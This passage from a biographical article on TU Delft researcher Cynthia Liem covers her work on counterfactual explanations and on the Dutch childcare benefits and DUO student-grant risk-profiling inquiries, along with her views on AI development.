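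They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. Implausibility here is a counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the target class, and cost is the distance an applicant has to move when age is fixed. They highlight that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, but that figure comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The results on the four real tabular datasets were more modest.

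| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Sensitivity to age, ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | no clear change | no clear change | 0.74 → 0.48 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 |

A second measure of implausibility fell by between 25% and 63% on these four datasets. Over all nine, the changes people would need to make shrank by about 19% on average, and the models became much harder to fool with small changes to the input. The results differed on Give Me Some Credit, where the required changes became far smaller but the model became more sensitive to age and its ordinary accuracy fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues offer several possible reasons without settling on one. The search also failed more often on some datasets, so fewer people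 would have received any advice.

ICAI AI for Fintech Research, a collaboration between TU Delft and the Dutch bank ING, paid for part of this work, but the experiments used public datasets and involved no loan applicants. The absence of applicants matters because distance is only a stand-in for effort. Two changes of equal distance can mean a month of saving for one person and years of study for another. The authors warn that an owner could also misuse the method by steering explanations towards features, such as education, that disadvantaged groups find harder to change.

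## What does Liem do today in teaching, public inquiries and debate?

Liem is an associate professor of responsible and trustworthy AI at TU Delft, according to her speaker biography for the 2026 PublicSpaces conference. Her CPDP biography says she had a major role in developing the courses Responsible Computer Science and Responsible AI. Both courses are mandatory in the university's master's programmes in Computer Science and AI. In July 2025 she told ict-research.nl that she sees it as her professional duty to teach about algorithmic bias and how systems amplify it. She traced that duty to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

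Outside Delft, she co-founded ICT Next Generation, a network of junior computer science academics, in 2015. It began with events at the ICT.OPEN conference and is now a special interest group of IPN, the national platform for ICT research. IPN's board has since added a seat for a junior researcher. From 2021 to 2026 she was a member of the Young Academy, a national body for researchers earlier in their careers. She was a finalist for the New Scientist Science Talent Award, and in 2024 she won the Dyson Pioneer Award at Harper's Bazaar's Women of the Year, which her TU Delft staff biography lists. That year she also won the Diversity Leader Award of Women in AI Netherlands for making AI more inclusive of marginalised groups and for her work with the public and policymakers, according to TU Delft's *Cynthia Liem Receives Women in AI Netherlands Diversity Leader Award*.

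### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can get part of their childcare costs back from the tax authority. For years the authority wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud and demanded the money back, which left many families deep in debt. A parliamentary committee called this "unprecedented injustice" in 2020, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Officials had known for years that the authority picked people for extra checks because of their non-Dutch nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office knew about ethnic profiling; no criminal consequences, says court* (2022).

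From April 2013 to July 2020, the authority used a machine learning model to help choose whom to check. The model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. In December 2021 the responsible state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the model never decided who was entitled to the benefit. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for and made the decisions themselves. The model therefore explains who came under suspicion better than how harshly officials then treated them.

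The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the model gave people on low incomes higher risk scores. Liem was the first technical expert to explain the model publicly, in Trouw. The article, *Hoe de Belastingdienst lage inkomens profileerde in de jacht op fraude* ("How the tax authority profiled low incomes in the hunt for fraud"), came out on or just before 23 November 2021, when NL Times reported on it in *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). The authority said in its defence that income and wrongful applications were statistically linked, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021) reported. It added that income was only a small part of the model, one of about twenty criteria.

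Liem (2023) gives several reasons to distrust such a link in *Wat is werkelijk relevant?*, the slides for a talk that October. One is the training data. A "good" file could be one that nobody had checked for a long time, while "bad" files came from various sources, some dubious, including the authority's fraud blacklist. Another is that the designers took inspiration from credit scoring, where "bad customer" has a fairly clear meaning because a bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays. A "bad file" could mean fraud or a mistake on a form.

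She also points to a feedback loop. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents make mistakes equally often, in 10% of applications. If officials check 400 files from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 40 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these files, with the unchecked ones counted as good, would rate the first group four times as risky, and officials using it would check that group more again. The statistical link would be real, but the uneven checking would have caused it. Music that nobody plays has the same problem of missing data, except that here the missing data benefits the people who are not checked.

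Liem told ict-research.nl that explaining the model had been "quite confrontational". She realised that, with her background and the information its designers had, she might have made the same modelling choices. This is more uncomfortable than blaming incompetence, because better designers would not have helped. In her slides, she sums up the problem as "working as intended", the reply programmers give when a reported fault turns out to follow the specification.

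### The inquiry at DUO

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch students who only claimed to have moved out, it sent inspectors to students' homes. From 2012 it gave every student with this grant a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents scored higher. Staff then started with the highest scores and chose by hand whom to visit.

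In June 2023, journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau reported that 367 of 376 students with lawyers defending them against DUO's accusations had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample, so the figure could not show how DUO selected students, but the imbalance was too large to ignore. DUO stopped using the risk profile on 21 June and switched to random checks.

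The education minister then commissioned an inquiry from the accountancy firm PwC, and DUO's board commissioned an internal one, described in DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). For the internal inquiry, DUO hired the foundation Algorithm Audit in September to analyse the selection process. On 3 November, DUO appointed Liem as independent *regisseur*, or director, part-time and on secondment from TU Delft.

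Liem's task as "regisseur" (director) was to check the quality and coherence of the separate studies, interpret them together and advise the board. She spoke with the auditors, DUO staff and the Council of Reflection, a temporary advisory group of sixteen people. The studies were already well advanced when she arrived, and she wrote in her own report of 15 January that she had not really directed their content. She added that doing so would have made her less independent, and wondered whether "regisseur" was the right word.

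#### What the auditors found

The data analysis was Algorithm Audit's work. The auditors compared DUO's targeted checks with two random samples from earlier years.

| | Year | Share of checks that found misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 387 students | 2014 | 3.6% |
| Random sample of 293 students | 2017 | 3.8% |
| Targeted checks | 2014 | 38.9% |
| Targeted checks | 2019 | 35.3% |

On these figures, the targeted process found misuse about ten times as often. But the figures cover the whole process, including the choices staff made by hand, so they do not show how much the three criteria contributed. In the random samples, the auditors found too little evidence that age or type of education predicted misuse, though some distance categories did. The samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total, and the auditors noted that a larger sample could change the result. Still, DUO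 had used the criteria for over a decade without adequate statistical support.

The auditors also found that staff picked students registered within two kilometres of their parents far more often than the risk scores warranted, probably because their work instructions were to look for such students. Distance therefore counted twice, in the risk score and in the manual selection.

Distance can be a proxy, an apparently neutral feature that correlates with a protected one such as ethnic origin. Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021), a report on the childcare benefits model, gives the postcode as an example. On average, adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents than those whose parents have no migration background. These statistics are not specifically about students, but they show how a rule could single people out by origin without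 mentioning it.

#### What Liem concluded

Liem saw no explicit or direct intent to discriminate. She also concluded that the inquiry could not refute the examples in the media, because nobody had been able to measure indirect discrimination. DUO held no usable data on students' migration background, and the national statistics office, CBS, had not yet agreed to supply any. The auditors refused to estimate migration background from neighbourhood statistics, and Liem supported them. Doing so would have required assumptions about how students, especially those living away from home, were spread across neighbourhoods.

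PwC did use neighbourhoods, and found that students in areas where many residents have a migration background had probably received more checks than their risk profile justified. On 16 January, the day after the date on Liem's report, CBS told DUO that it could link the data after all. Algorithm Audit's follow-up study then found that DUO had labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff had picked them for home visits six times as often. The two methods are not directly comparable, but PwC seems to have been right about the direction of the bias and to have underestimated its size. Liem's caution was methodologically sound, but it left the inquiry's main question open.

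Liem recommended that DUO staff discuss what they regard as a normal living situation, since ideas about living near one's parents differ between cultures. She wanted DUO to record objections and appeals in a way that would reveal patterns. She also warned against looking for a single standard test of fairness, because the available tests measure different things and no system can satisfy them all at once. For example, if 20 of 1,000 students in one group and 40 of 1,000 in another misuse the grant, a flawless inspector would visit exactly those 60 and fail any test that requires equal visiting rates. To pass, the inspector would have to visit honest students in the first group or miss misuse in the second.

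Some staff disliked the random checks because these left little room for their expertise. Liem saw the checks as an opportunity and advised DUO to study the cases of misuse that neither staff nor the old profile would have flagged, which targeted checks normally miss. This would break the kind of loop she had described in the benefits model. With such data and proper safeguards, she could imagine DUO partly returning to risk profiles.

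She also wrote that the old profile was an automated version of risk indicators that human experts had named, not AI. Many public bodies have used such profiles, so rules that cover only machine learning could miss them.

Liem supported DUO's proposal to focus on learning rather than deeper research on the past. That is reasonable advice for changing an organisation's culture, but research on the past turned out to matter most for the students.

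#### What the government did next

On 1 March 2024 the minister told parliament that the checks had amounted to indirect discrimination, and apologised. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) gives the number of students visited between 2012 and 2023 as about 26,800. DUO found misuse in roughly a third of these cases. PwC did not examine individual files, so it could not say how many of those findings were correct.

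In October 2024 a court in Overijssel rejected DUO's evidence against one student because it came from a discriminatory selection. The next minister expected other courts to follow, and announced in the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister* of 11 November 2024 that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This affects about 10,000 students and costs more than €47 million, not counting administration. The minister acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had deliberately misused the grant, and called this undesirable, but DUO had no other evidence to tell them apart from the other students.

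DUO began repayments in September 2025. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister* of 2 April 2026, the government also accepted liability for damages. It planned to offer €500 to students who had only had a visit, and €2,000 plus interest to those who also had to pay. Students in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The government expected this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and aimed to finish in 2030.

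### Her views on AI

Liem still supports developing AI after both affairs. In Liem and Evans (April 2021), she said that it could bring cultural heritage to more people and help them make discoveries they would otherwise miss. At a panel on racism in AI in Amsterdam in March 2023, she argued for continuing to develop it because it "holds up a mirror to us" and can make discrimination visible. Van den Beukel (2023) reported her remarks in *Panel discussion on racism in AI* for the university newspaper Folia. The DUO case only partly supports her argument, because its records revealed the pattern only after journalists had raised the alarm and CBS had supplied the missing data.

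At the same panel, Liem said that she sometimes turned down proposals for predictive algorithms, and that she did not believe an algorithm for screening job applicants could be neutral. She had worked on such screening herself, and in 2025 she still listed hiring among her research topics. Her stated aim then was "fairer" procedures, which is compatible with thinking that neutral ones are impossible.

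Her best-known remark on accuracy comes from the 2021 interview, in answer to a question about attracting more women to the field. She said that talk of "being the strongest" and getting the most accurate model from the most data had an "alpha male vibe" that had not always made her comfortable. A model that is 99% accurate, she argued, may make errors that are more catastrophic or harder to explain than those of a model that is 90% accurate. If $h$ is the average harm per error, the more accurate model does more harm overall when

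$$0.01\,h_{99} > 0.10\,h_{90}$$

that is, when its errors are on average more than ten times as harmful. This can happen if, for example, the weaker model makes many trivial mistakes and the stronger one occasionally makes a dangerous mistake of its own. It can't happen if the stronger model makes only some of the mistakes that the weaker one also makes. Liem gave no example, so her remark is a reason to examine the errors, not to prefer the less accurate model.

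In the 2025 interview, Liem said that computer scientists used to see themselves as Calimero, the cartoon chick who complains that nobody notices him because he is small. Now that AI is a major public issue, she said, they have suddenly become Superman and should be "mindful of hubris". She and Altmeyer make a similar case about research in their 2024 paper on claims about AGI.

She also said that industry dominates both the technology and the people who work on it, and that publicly funded academics have a duty to broaden and complement industry's perspective. She accepts that academics can work with companies, and Google and a partnership with ING have both helped fund her own research.
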